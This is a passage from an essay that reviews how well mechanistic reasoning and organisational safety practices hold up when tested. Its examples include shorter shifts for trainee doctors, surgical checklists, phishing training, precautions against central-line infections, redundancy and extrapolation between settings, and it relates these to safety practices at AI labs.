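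| An offsetting pathway was missing or underestimated | Heart drugs made a shortage of blood more deadly | Count deaths from every cause, including in patients who seem to be responding well |
| The mechanism was wrong | Infants were no safer from choking on their stomachs | Look for direct evidence of the link, such as records of choking deaths |
| The effect held only in the laboratory | St John's wort did not lower hormone levels in people | Repeat the measurement in ordinary patients |

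The last example comes from Howick and colleagues. In the laboratory, the herbal remedy St John's wort makes certain enzymes more active. These enzymes help break down about half of all known drugs, as well as many steroid hormones, so people who take the remedy should have less of those hormones. But in a clinical study, it did not seem to lower the levels of male sex hormones. Howick and colleagues presume that the body compensated in some way. The laboratory finding was correct, but laboratory researchers exclude as many outside influences as they can, and one of those influences may cancel the effect in a patient.

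Some failures belong in more than one row. The heart drugs changed a surrogate without improving the outcome, probably mainly because of an offsetting pathway. Distinguishing the two kinds of failure still helps in deciding what to do next. A drug that avoids the offsetting pathway might help if that pathway cancelled a real benefit, but if the surrogate has nothing to do with the outcome, a safer drug with the same effect on the surrogate will not help.

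Wilde's *The EBM+ movement* (2023) gives two reasons why mechanistic reasoning has a poor record. The first is storytelling. A convincing account discourages further investigation, so a false mechanism can survive for a long time. The advice about infants fits this well. The second is incompleteness, Solomon's worry that further mechanisms may be hidden. More research on the known links can correct a false story, but it may never reveal a pathway that nobody is looking for.

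Andersen (2012), in *Mechanisms*, argues that predictions about how a faulty mechanism will respond to treatment fail in systematic ways because the body is complex in ways particular to evolved systems. The heart drugs illustrate how this could happen. They block channels that carry every normal heartbeat as well as the extra ones, so doctors cannot suppress the extra beats without affecting the normal ones. Evolution reuses parts where an engineer might have built separate circuits, and the body also tends to compensate when something changes. Andersen still considers mechanisms useful for deciding how a recommendation for a whole population applies to an individual patient.

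If she is right, the failures should be less common in systems that people have designed part by part. A storage system that blocks unapproved copying fits this description much better than a human heart does. But nobody designed the working habits of the employees who approve the copies, and engineers train neural networks instead of designing each part, so many mechanisms at an AI lab resemble the body in this respect. Attackers also deliberately look for ways around a safeguard, and medicine rarely faces a similar problem except with microbes and tumours.

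### How typical the failures are

The cases above are famous because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often mechanistic reasoning fails. According to Wilde, Howick has compiled a list of useless or harmful treatments that doctors recommended because of mechanisms, but estimating a failure rate would also require counting the treatments that worked as expected. Some of the entries are debatable. Wilde writes that doctors now think there is no benefit in treating fluid in the middle ear with grommets, small tubes that surgeons put in the eardrum to drain it. Other reviewers have found a small improvement in hearing that fades within months.

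Studies of medical reversals come closer to a fair test. A reversal occurs when a new and usually better study contradicts a practice that doctors already use. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Reversal*, examined ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of 2,044 articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested an established one. The results were:

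| Result for the established practice | Articles | Share of the 363 |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 146 | 40% |
| Confirmed | 138 | 38% |
| Inconclusive | 79 | 22% |

Established practices therefore failed about as often as they passed. This doesn't mean that 40% of medicine is wrong, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt than one nobody questions, such as setting broken legs, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results.

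In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) later found 396 reversals in just over 3,000 randomised trials published in three leading journals over fifteen years. This rate of 13% is not directly comparable with the earlier review's 40%, because the denominator includes trials of new treatments, which could not have reversed anything. Dividing the earlier review's 146 reversals by all 1,344 articles about a practice gives a similar figure, 11%, so the two reviews are roughly consistent. The 40% is more relevant to how established practices fare when researchers test them.

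Neither percentage measures how often mechanistic reasoning alone fails, because some of the reversed practices also had favourable comparisons of patients behind them, as hormone therapy did, and some had little more than custom. The reviews cannot show whether practices that doctors adopted only because of a mechanism did better or worse than average. They may have done worse, since they had less evidence to begin with, or better, if doctors skip comparisons only when the mechanism is very secure, as Howick's conditions require.

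### How much good evidence about a mechanism is worth

Drug development provides a better estimate, because companies usually choose a drug for its mechanism before testing it in people, and the failures are recorded. A drug typically acts on a target, such as a protein that the company believes contributes to a disease. Companies first test the idea in cells and animals, but only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

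Some drug targets also have genetic evidence behind them. Researchers can check whether people who inherit a less active version of the gene for a target protein get the disease less often. For example, people who inherit inactive versions of a gene called PCSK9 have low LDL cholesterol and less heart disease. Companies developed drugs that block the protein this gene makes, and large trials later found that the drugs prevent heart attacks. People with high HDL cholesterol also have fewer heart attacks. By contrast, though, a genetic variant that raises HDL did not seem to protect its carriers, and several drugs that raised HDL failed in trials.

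*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared thousands of drug programmes, each a target paired with a disease, according to whether human genetics linked the two. Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first human trials to approval. An influential 2015 estimate had put the advantage at about twofold.

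In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024) classified the reasons researchers gave for stopping 28,561 trials early. When there was no strong genetic evidence for a drug's target, trials were more likely to stop because the drug didn't work. This makes it less likely that the advantage of genetically supported drugs comes only from companies putting more money into them.

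If a programme without genetic support has a 10% chance of success, one with support has a chance of about

0.10 × 2.6 = 0.26

Good evidence about the mechanism more than doubles a drug's chance of success, but the drug will still fail about three times out of four. The chance of success with genetic support is slightly lower if 10% is the average for all programmes, because that average already includes the programmes with support. If one programme in ten has support, the chance is about 8.6% without it and 22% with it. Genetic support would make success more likely than failure only if the chance without it were above 19%.

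A trial result changes the estimate much more. Suppose that a trial has an 80% chance of a positive result if the drug works and a 5% chance if it does not. A positive result would then raise a 10% estimate to 64%. Starting from 26%, it would raise the estimate to about 85%. The evidence about the mechanism is useful in both situations, but it cannot replace the trial. (This treats the chance of reaching the market as if it were the chance that the drug works, which is only roughly true.)

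Companies also abandon drugs because of side effects, cost or a change of strategy, so a 10% success rate does not mean that 90% of the mechanisms were wrong. Genetic support, however, is unusually good mechanistic evidence. Chance largely determines which version of a gene a child inherits, so comparing people with different versions resembles a randomised trial of the target. Genetic evidence also concerns the disease itself, in people, over a whole lifetime, which avoids many of the problems with surrogates and laboratory conditions. Most evidence about how a safety practice would work is weaker than this, and it would be surprising if it improved the odds by as much as a factor of 2.6.

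No one knows what base rate to use for safety practices at AI labs. A practice that employees follow reliably and has few side effects could have a much better chance of working than a new drug. But a lab that estimates this chance only from how convincing the explanation sounds will probably overestimate it, because nearly all of the failed drugs had convincing explanations too.

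## How well-reasoned organisational safety practices fared when tested

An organisational safety practice works by changing what people do, and people can respond to it in ways its designers did not intend. They may take more risk, as drivers do when they brake later because their car has better brakes. They may put more effort into whatever the practice measures and less into everything else, or sign for checks they never made. They may also pass the risk to someone else, as a tired doctor does when she goes home on time and leaves her patients with a colleague who has never met them. How often people do these things depends on workload, management and habit, which differ between organisations and change from year to year. Heart cells work in much the same way in every hospital, so a trial of a heart drug in one hospital is a better guide to results in another than a trial of a safety practice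 would be.

Hospitals are a good place to study such practices because harm to patients is common enough to measure. *Making Health Care Safer II* (2013), a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, covered 41 patient safety practices and found at least moderate evidence for 20 of them. Some practices had worked in a research setting but failed when more hospitals adopted them.

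### Shorter shifts for trainee doctors

Trainee doctors, called residents in the United States, have long worked shifts of 24 hours or more. The argument for shorter shifts is that residents will sleep more, stay more alert, make fewer mistakes and harm fewer patients. The link between sleep and alertness has strong support. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* describes an analysis of 60 studies in which performance on a wide variety of tests fell by 1.5 standard deviations after less than 30 hours awake. But most of the evidence against long hours comes from laboratory tests like these, which use performance as a stand-in for harm to patients.

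An early trial supported more of the argument for shorter shifts. In 2004 Christopher Landrigan, Charles Czeisler and colleagues reported that medical residents working in intensive care at a Boston hospital made serious errors 36% more often when their schedule included frequent shifts of 24 hours or more than when no shift exceeded 16 hours. In 2011 the body that accredits American residency programmes limited first-year residents to 16-hour shifts.

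Two large trials then compared this limit with more flexible rules. The FIRST trial randomly assigned 117 surgical programmes to keep the standard rules or to waive those on shift length and time off between shifts. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1% died or had a serious complication under the flexible rules, compared with 9.0% under the standard ones. The iCOMPARE trial did much the same with 63 internal medicine programmes. The 30-day death rate fell from 12.6% to 12.5% under flexible rules and from 12.7% to 12.2% under standard rules, and the difference between these falls could easily be due to chance.

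The iCOMPARE researchers aimed to show that flexible rules would not worsen the change in mortality by more than one percentage point. Landrigan and Czeisler (2019), in *Patient Safety under Flexible and Standard Duty-Hour Rules*, called this threshold unreasonable. Their criticism has merit. Even if medical errors caused a quarter of the deaths, which is probably far too high an estimate, fatal errors would have to rise by about a third to raise total mortality by one point. The trial could therefore have missed a smaller increase that still killed many people.

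Some steps in the reasoning also turned out to be weak. Interns in iCOMPARE slept about seven hours a day, and those with longer shifts slept no less, according to Penn Medicine. If shorter shifts did not give interns more sleep, fatigue could hardly explain any difference in their patients' outcomes. In FIRST, residents under the standard rules were more likely to say that they had left during an operation (13.2% against 7.0%) or handed over a patient with an active problem (46.3% against 32.0%). These handovers could have offset any benefit of shorter shifts, because the doctor who takes over knows less about the patient. In 2017 the accreditation body allowed first-year residents to work up to 28 hours again.

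Landrigan and Czeisler's own group then ran a trial, ROSTERS, that measured most of the chain. Six children's intensive care units each used both schedules for eight months, in random order (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*). Doctors followed the residents around the clock and nurses reviewed patients' charts. Two other doctors, who did not know which schedule was in use, then classified each suspected error. A serious error was one that harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so.

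| Measurement | Shifts of 24 hours or more | Shifts of 16 hours or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Hours slept per week | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| Days with less than four hours' sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Residents' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |

Residents slept more and did better on tests of alertness, as the argument predicted, but they made serious errors more often. The estimated increase, adjusted for hospital and period, was 53% (95% confidence interval 37% to 72%). Errors rose in three units, stayed about the same in two, and fell by three quarters in one.

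The most likely explanation is workload. When residents worked fewer hours, fewer were present at a time, so each resident looked after about 30% more patients. In the 2004 trial, the hospital had added a fourth resident to the usual three to keep the workload constant. In ROSTERS, errors rose in the three units with the highest starting workloads and fell in the one with the lowest. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* reports that the starting workload ranged from four or five patients per resident at one site to ten at another.

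Landrigan and colleagues had not designed the trial to test the workload explanation, which they call exploratory. When they adjusted for the exact number of patients per resident, the short shifts appeared to reduce errors by 46%. When they sorted workloads into four groups instead, the reduction was 26%, and with three groups, errors appeared to increase by 32%. The explanation is not well established because the result depends so much on how the data are grouped. More frequent handovers are another possible explanation, but handovers increased in all six units and errors increased in only three.

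*The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reviewed 108 studies of shorter shifts, eight of them randomised trials. Across all the studies that measured deaths within 30 days, shorter shifts were associated with about 11% lower odds of death, but the two randomised trials among them showed no benefit. Many of the other studies compared patients before and after a reform, so any other improvement in medicine over the same years would look like an effect of shorter shifts. When Daitch and colleagues removed studies that ran for more than five years, the association disappeared outside surgery.

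Residents may have benefited more than their patients. One study in the review linked the 2011 limits to 24% fewer car crashes among first-year residents and over 40% fewer injuries from needles and other sharp objects. The study was not randomised, but these harms depend mainly on the resident's fatigue and much less on who covers the ward after she leaves.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They include the patient's identity, the timing of antibiotics and the count of sponges. Forgetting to check any of these can cause serious harm, and checking them takes little time.

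Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. They recorded the outcomes of 3,733 operations before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group of hospitals that didn't use the checklist.

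The study includes some evidence about the mechanism, because Haynes and colleagues recorded whether patients received six basic safety measures, such as timely antibiotics. The share who missed at least one fell by about a third, from 65.8% to 43.3%. Even if every death had occurred among these patients, a one-third drop in their number would explain only a one-third drop in deaths, but deaths fell by almost half. The rest of the drop could have come from better teamwork, which the researchers could not measure, from fewer missed measures among patients who still missed some, from other changes at the hospitals, or from chance.

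Hospitals around the world adopted the surgical safety checklist quickly, and Ontario's government made hospitals report publicly how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three-month periods before and after its introduction at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

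This result rules out an effect as large as the one in 2009, but not a smaller, useful one. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. If the observed drop of 0.06 percentage points was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths among the patients in the second period, which would easily justify a few minutes' conversation.

Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher at Harvard, replied in an editorial that the checklist probably failed because the teams were not really using it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* summarises his argument. He may be right, since a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing his hands. But Urbach and colleagues were evaluating a mandate, and if mandates lead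 people to tick boxes, that is part of their effect. As with the mask trials in which hardly anybody wore a mask, somebody would have to observe what the teams did to find out whether Leape is right.

A later randomised trial suggests that the checklist can work when hospitals introduce it carefully. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Urbach and colleagues note that the only earlier studies to find effects as large as those in 2009 included team training or a more comprehensive set of checklists. "Use a checklist" therefore describes at least two practices, and there is weaker evidence for the one that spread most easily, which is mandating the checklist.

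### Phishing training

A phishing email tricks its reader into clicking a link or giving away a password. Many companies send their own fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The reasoning is that people learn best just after making a mistake, so they will recognise the next attack.

Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues tested anti-phishing training at UC San Diego Health in a study published in 2025. They randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to different kinds of training or to none, and sent them ten fake phishing campaigns over eight months. On average, the failure rate of trained employees was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained ones. How recently employees had completed the compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference.

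One reason the researchers saw for this was that people usually spent less than a minute on the training page, and many closed it immediately. Employees who completed an interactive version were about 19% less likely to click on later emails, but people who finish optional training are probably more careful anyway. The content of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake request to update an email password, while about 30% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy.

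Clicks are also a surrogate, because an attacker often needs only one employee to make a mistake. If an attacker emails 100 people and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the result is still above 99.9%. A security key that does not work on fake websites would protect an account even when its owner falls for the email.

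### Infections from central lines

A central line is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein, often in the neck or chest. Bacteria can travel along it and infect the blood. In 2003 Peter Pronovost and colleagues began a programme in Michigan's intensive care units to prevent these infections. Doctors had to wash their hands, cover the patient with a full sterile sheet, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove lines that the patient no longer needed. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, and each unit received regular reports of its infection rate.

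Across 103 units, the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient had a central line). In *Trends in adverse events over time*, Shojania and Thomas call the result a landmark in patient safety, but they also list three weaknesses. The study had no control group, about 40% of the potential monthly data were missing, and clinicians decided when to test a patient's blood. A unit that ordered fewer tests would find fewer infections even if just as many patients had one.

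England ran a similar programme, Matching Michigan, between 2009 and 2011. Bion and colleagues (2013) reported that infections in adult intensive care fell from 3.7 to 1.5 per 1,000 catheter-days. But units joined in stages, and those still waiting to join were improving too. The decline did not speed up after staff received the training. Shojania and Thomas also mention an attempt to replicate the Michigan programme in which the intervention and control groups improved by similar amounts.

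The decline among the waiting units in England has two possible explanations. The rate may have been falling for unrelated reasons, in which case the programme was unnecessary. Or staff at those units may have already heard about Michigan and been taking the same precautions, in which case the precautions worked and only the formal programme was unnecessary.

A randomised trial in 45 American intensive care units had more favourable results (Marsteller et al., 2012). Units were assigned to start the programme immediately or later. The infection rate fell from 4.5 to 1.3 per 1,000 catheter-days in the units that started immediately, and from 2.7 to 2.2 in those that were waiting. The different starting rates weaken the comparison, but the waiting units also improved substantially once they joined.

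The evidence for the precautions against these infections is better than the evidence for shorter shifts or phishing training, and several differences could explain this. The precautions were specific, and clinical studies had already supported each one. The causal chain is also short. If chlorhexidine kills the bacteria on the skin around the tube, fewer are left to enter the blood, whatever the staff think of the programme. Residents' schedules, by contrast, affect nearly everything that happens on a ward.

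Nurses and doctors could also tell within a few months, from the infections in their own unit, whether the precautions were working. A unit with ten patients on central lines has about 300 catheter-days a month, so it would have two or three infections a month at Michigan's original rate and about one every ten weeks at the final rate. Anyone who only pretended to follow the precautions would have had to explain the infections. Shojania and Thomas argue for measuring the specific harm that a practice targets, because reviews of all harm in a hospital are not sensitive enough to detect most improvements.

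None of these differences is a complete explanation. The surgical checklist also contains specific steps with good evidence behind them, such as giving antibiotics within an hour before the first cut. The Ontario hospitals reported how often they used the checklist, while the Michigan units reported how many patients got infections. This difference in reporting may have mattered as much as the content of the two lists.

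### When an extra safeguard makes things worse

Engineers often improve safety with redundancy, meaning more than one component or person able to do the same job. If each of two guards misses one intruder in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged this reasoning in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guards at nuclear facilities. He describes three ways in which redundancy can lower safety:

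- common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards, or an added safeguard creates a new way for the system to fail
- diffusion of responsibility, in which each person relaxes because somebody else is also checking
- overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. They had 27 programmers or teams write the same program separately, then ran every version on the same million inputs. The programs were reliable individually, but there were 1,255 inputs on which two or more of them failed, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. The programmers had made related mistakes on the difficult parts of the problem. A second program still helped, but much less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

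Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine in an Australian children's hospital, where the rules required a second nurse to check most of them. A second nurse nearly always took part, so the records would have shown almost perfect compliance, but she worked out the answer independently in only about 1% of cases. Usually the first nurse told her what it should be, and these checks were not associated with fewer errors. The study was observational, but it fits what Sagan predicts.

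In a well-known test of overcompensation, researchers in Munich in the 1980s compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and observers found that their drivers braked harder and took corners more sharply. Some people also drive faster when they wear a seat belt, but seat belts clearly save lives. Overcompensation usually cancels some of a safety device's benefit, and only occasionally all of it.

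Most of this evidence shows only that redundancy helps less than expected, whereas Sagan claims that it can do harm. An extra safeguard does harm only if it adds a danger of its own or greatly weakens the existing safeguards. An extra guard can add a danger, since any guard might be a thief. Two of the armed guards protecting Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, killed her in 1984.

Suppose a site has a 2% yearly chance of an attempted theft by outsiders, each guard independently stops half of such attempts, and each guard has a 0.1% chance of stealing the material himself. With n guards, the yearly risk of theft is approximately

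0.02 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.001 × n

This is 1.1% with one guard and falls to about 0.5% with four. It then rises again, and with ten guards it is back to 1.0%. (The numbers are invented, and the best number of guards depends on them.)

The rule that two employees must approve any copying of a model's weights does not have this problem, because the second employee can refuse a copy but cannot make one alone. It can still suffer from diffusion of responsibility. If one employee alone would catch 80% of malicious requests, but each of two employees catches only 50% because they rely on each other, the pair catches 75%. Each must catch more than about 55% for the pair to do better than one employee. A lab could measure this by sending fake requests to single employees and to pairs, without letting either member of a pair see the other's decision.

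### Safety science's criticism of itself

Some safety researchers think their field rarely checks whether its recommendations prevent accidents. In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish what organisations do in the name of safety, such as meetings, audits, forms and risk assessments, from whatever protects people from injury. These activities can also satisfy a regulator, reassure customers or show employees that managers care, so an organisation may continue them for decades even if they have no effect on accidents.

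Rae and Provan accept that some safety work may be useful, but object that people assume it affects the danger and seldom check whether it does. Ontario's checklists may be an example, since hospitals could meet the reporting requirement almost perfectly without a measurable drop in deaths.

Rae and Rob Alexander had described a related problem, probative blindness, in 2017. An activity has this fault when it makes people more confident about safety without giving them the knowledge to justify it. Suppose managers think there is a 20% chance that a project has a serious hidden danger. If a review that would detect the danger nine times in ten finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If the review would detect it only one time in twenty, the chance falls only to 19%. Both reviews produce the same reassuring report. Managers can tell them apart only if they know how often each would have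 found a real problem, which they could learn by planting problems for the reviewers to find.

Engineers have an older term, "paper safety", for a similar fault. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses it for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020), Rae, Provan, Alexander and a colleague argued that safety researchers propose too many theories and study too little of the work their theories are about. They want researchers to observe practices directly, describe how people currently work before prescribing changes, and cooperate more closely with the people who do the work.

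In 2002, after a review had given low ratings to several popular patient safety practices, Leape and two colleagues argued that demanding evidence for each practice would delay sensible measures. They pointed to anaesthesia, which became far safer through many small improvements that nobody had tested in trials. Kaveh Shojania and others who had worked on the review replied that specific clinical measures had been studied more often and more rigorously than measures such as teamwork training. The history of anaesthesia suggests that untested improvements can together make care safer, but it can't show which were worth making.

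AHRQ's reviewers make the more practical objection that even where a controlled trial is possible, its fixed procedures may prevent staff from adapting the practice to local conditions. They therefore accept other study designs, but ask researchers to explain why the practice should work, describe how staff actually carried it out, and look for unexpected effects. This objection does not count against the manifesto, which asks mainly for observation.

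There is also good evidence that some safety work does affect accidents. California's workplace safety agency chose some companies for inspection at random, and Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar companies that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected companies, and the researchers found no sign that these companies lost jobs or sales. An inspector can order a company to put a guard on a dangerous machine, and the guard continues to protect workers after the inspection.

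## Carrying a safety practice over from another industry

Inspections reduced injuries at Californian workplaces, but nobody has tested whether they would make an AI lab safer. To argue that they would is to extrapolate, or infer that what worked in one population or setting will work in another. The case for most practices proposed for AI labs includes some extrapolation. Incident reporting has a track record in aviation, two-person rules in nuclear facilities, and internal audit in banking. Some of these records are good, but the people and the work differ from those in an AI lab.

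### A nutrition programme that failed in its second country

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright illustrates the risk with two programmes against child malnutrition. The first, funded by the World Bank, began in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu in 1980. Village workers weighed young children every month, gave extra food to those who were growing too slowly, and taught mothers how to feed their children better. According to surveys cited by Howick and colleagues, severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, reports that the Bank's evaluators credited half to three quarters of the decline in the programme's areas to this and other nutrition programmes.

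In 1995 the Bank approved a similar programme for Bangladesh. The programme's monitoring showed large falls in severe malnutrition, and the Bank decided to expand the programme nationally before anyone had evaluated it. But malnutrition was falling across the country because harvests and incomes had grown and rice had become cheaper. When evaluators compared children in the programme with similar children elsewhere, they found no significant average effect, although the most malnourished children did benefit. The Bank's operational staff had rated the outcome satisfactory, but the World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005) rated it "moderately unsatisfactory".

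White (2009), in *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation*, went through the causal chain to find out where it had broken.

| Link | What the evaluators found in Bangladesh |
|---|---|
| Mothers bring their children to be weighed | About 90% did, but fewer of those who lived with a mother-in-law in conservative areas |
| Workers enrol the right children | Most workers could not tell from sample growth charts which children to enrol |
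| The child gets more food | Some families gave the food to somebody else, or gave it in place of a normal meal |
| Mothers apply what they learn | They knew more, but men did the shopping and mothers-in-law often ran the household |
| Eating more in pregnancy makes babies heavier at birth | The mother's weight before pregnancy matters more |

Cartwright's explanation is that a policy rarely produces its effect alone. It needs support factors, which are the other conditions a cause needs in order to act, as a match needs oxygen to burn. She writes the outcome for one person as

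Y = a + bX + W

where X is the policy, a is a baseline and W is the contribution of unrelated causes. The term b is the amount by which the policy changes the outcome for that person. It looks like a constant, but it depends on the person's support factors, and a randomised trial measures only its average among the people in the trial.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nutrition programme adds 0.5 kg to a child's weight if the mother decides what the child eats, and nothing otherwise. The average gain is 0.4 kg in a region where mothers decide in 80% of households, but 0.1 kg in a region where they decide in 20%. Even a flawless trial in the first region would overstate the benefit in the second by a factor of four. Cartwright complains that researchers who have shown that a policy works somewhere often write as if it works in general, and will therefore work for the reader.

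Whether a policy works in a new place also depends on how people describe it. Rol and Cartwright (2012), in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, argue that "counsel the mother" was too concrete a description of what helped in Tamil Nadu. "Counsel whoever distributes the food" might have worked in both Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh. In Mayfair, a wealthy part of London, they suggest that person would probably be the nanny. The broader description covers more places, but a planner who relies on it needs local knowledge to decide whom to counsel. That knowledge was available in Bangladesh, since White's team learned about the role of mothers-in-law from anthropologists' work.

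These explanations were made in hindsight, and the Tamil Nadu programme's success is less certain than it sounds. White remarks that nobody had evaluated the programme rigorously by the standards of 2009. Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, attributes its results partly to strong commitment and careful design of the work in the villages. If he is right, a country could have copied every listed activity and still left out much of what made the programme work.

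Support factors can also run out. *Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright, 2012) discusses how California tried to repeat Tennessee's success with smaller school classes but didn't have enough good teachers or classrooms. AI labs could have the same difficulty with outside evaluators. The few people qualified to test a frontier model may do excellent work for the first lab that hires them, but they cannot do it for a dozen labs at once.

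### The extrapolator's circle

An obvious precaution before copying a practice is to check that the mechanism is the same in both places. The philosopher Daniel Steel discussed a difficulty with this check, which he called the extrapolator's circle, in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. Suppose a practice works in aviation through the chain X → Z → Y. To check that the mechanism is shared, a lab would have to learn that X leads to Z and Z leads to Y in its own setting. By the time it knows enough to tell whether the aviation record applies, it already knows that the practice works, so the record adds nothing.

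Steel's answer is comparative process tracing, in which researchers compare only part of the mechanism. They proceed as follows:

1. Work out the mechanism, stage by stage, in the setting where the effect is known.
2. Use knowledge of related cases to decide at which stages the new setting is most likely to differ.
3. Compare the two settings at those stages, and especially at late stages through which any effect has to pass. Steel calls these bottlenecks. An earlier difference matters only if it changes what reaches the bottleneck.
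4. If the settings are alike there, infer that the cause has the same kind of effect in both.

His main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould that grows on food. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but much less readily in mice, so researchers wanted to know which animal's response is closer to that of people. All three species begin to break the poison down in the same way. In the next stage, mice neutralise the product very effectively, but rats and people do not. In rats the surviving product attaches to DNA in the liver and causes mutations, and researchers saw similar mutations in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were the better guide to the poison's effect on people.

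This method supports only a modest conclusion. Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book, that Steel assumes the mechanism has no pathways pulling in opposite directions and infers only that the cause has its effect in at least some members of the new population. Researchers could not have used the rats to estimate how many people would get cancer. If a lab had an offsetting pathway, it could not even rely on the direction of the effect.

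### Four objections to comparing mechanisms

Howick and colleagues raise four objections to using mechanisms in this way. One is that people often misidentify or miss mechanisms, so an unknown pathway may bypass the supposed bottleneck. Extra heartbeats looked like a bottleneck on the way to sudden death, but the drugs that suppressed them killed patients by another route. Another objection is that scientists learn about most mechanisms in tightly controlled laboratories, so applying that knowledge outside the laboratory also requires extrapolation. A third is that mechanisms can behave irregularly, as when epilepsy drugs sometimes cause seizures, so two populations might share a mechanism and still respond differently.

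Howick and colleagues' last objection is that Steel does not avoid the circle. Researchers learned that people process aflatoxin as rats do only by studying people, so Howick and colleagues conclude that studying rats was redundant.

This goes too far. They themselves point out that one of the human studies Steel relied on used blood samples in a laboratory and did not measure cancer, so it could not show by itself that aflatoxin causes cancer in people. The rats did get cancer, but that alone could not show that people would. The method requires only that each study supply something the other lacks, and these studies did.

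The objection about missing mechanisms is harder to answer. Researchers use what they already know to choose which stages to compare, so a planner who didn't know about the authority of mothers-in-law in Bangladesh would not have thought to compare it with the situation in Tamil Nadu. Even a planner who did know could have made things worse. Howick and colleagues imagine consultants who have the food delivered straight to mothers, and resentful husbands and mothers-in-law who then become abusive. White's team recommended inviting husbands and mothers-in-law to the counselling, which seems less likely to provoke them, though nobody had tested that either.

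Howick and colleagues still accept that knowledge of mechanisms can help, often as a warning. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen did well in trials on patients aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and liver function declines in frail old people, so doctors had grounds for suspicion before anyone died. One important difference between settings is enough to cast doubt on a transfer, so justifying one requires some confidence that no such difference remains.

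Extrapolation is harder still when nobody has tried the practice in the new setting. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that people had already eaten aflatoxin and developed liver cancer, so researchers only had to find out whether the aflatoxin had caused the cancer. Policymakers, by contrast, usually want to predict the effect of something new. His example is free bed nets, which prevent malaria if people sleep under them, but which people in some places use for fishing. Before anyone hands out nets in a district, its statistics cannot show how residents will use them.

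Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately and asking people about the rest. Researchers can check whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes and ask residents how they would use a net. People may misjudge or misreport their future behaviour, so he recommends checking their answers against other sources, such as what they expect their neighbours to do.

A lab considering an imported practice starts in the same position as the district without nets. Once the district tries the nets, it can soon count its malaria cases and hardly needs results from anywhere else. A lab that tries a safety practice can observe the early stages of the mechanism, but catastrophes are too rare for it to observe the last one, so evidence from other industries remains useful. Unfortunately, Steel's method depends most on comparing late stages, which a lab can observe least.

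### What high-reliability organisations do

People often propose borrowing principles from organisations that run dangerous technology with few serious accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley began studying three such organisations, which they called high-reliability organisations: US Navy aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

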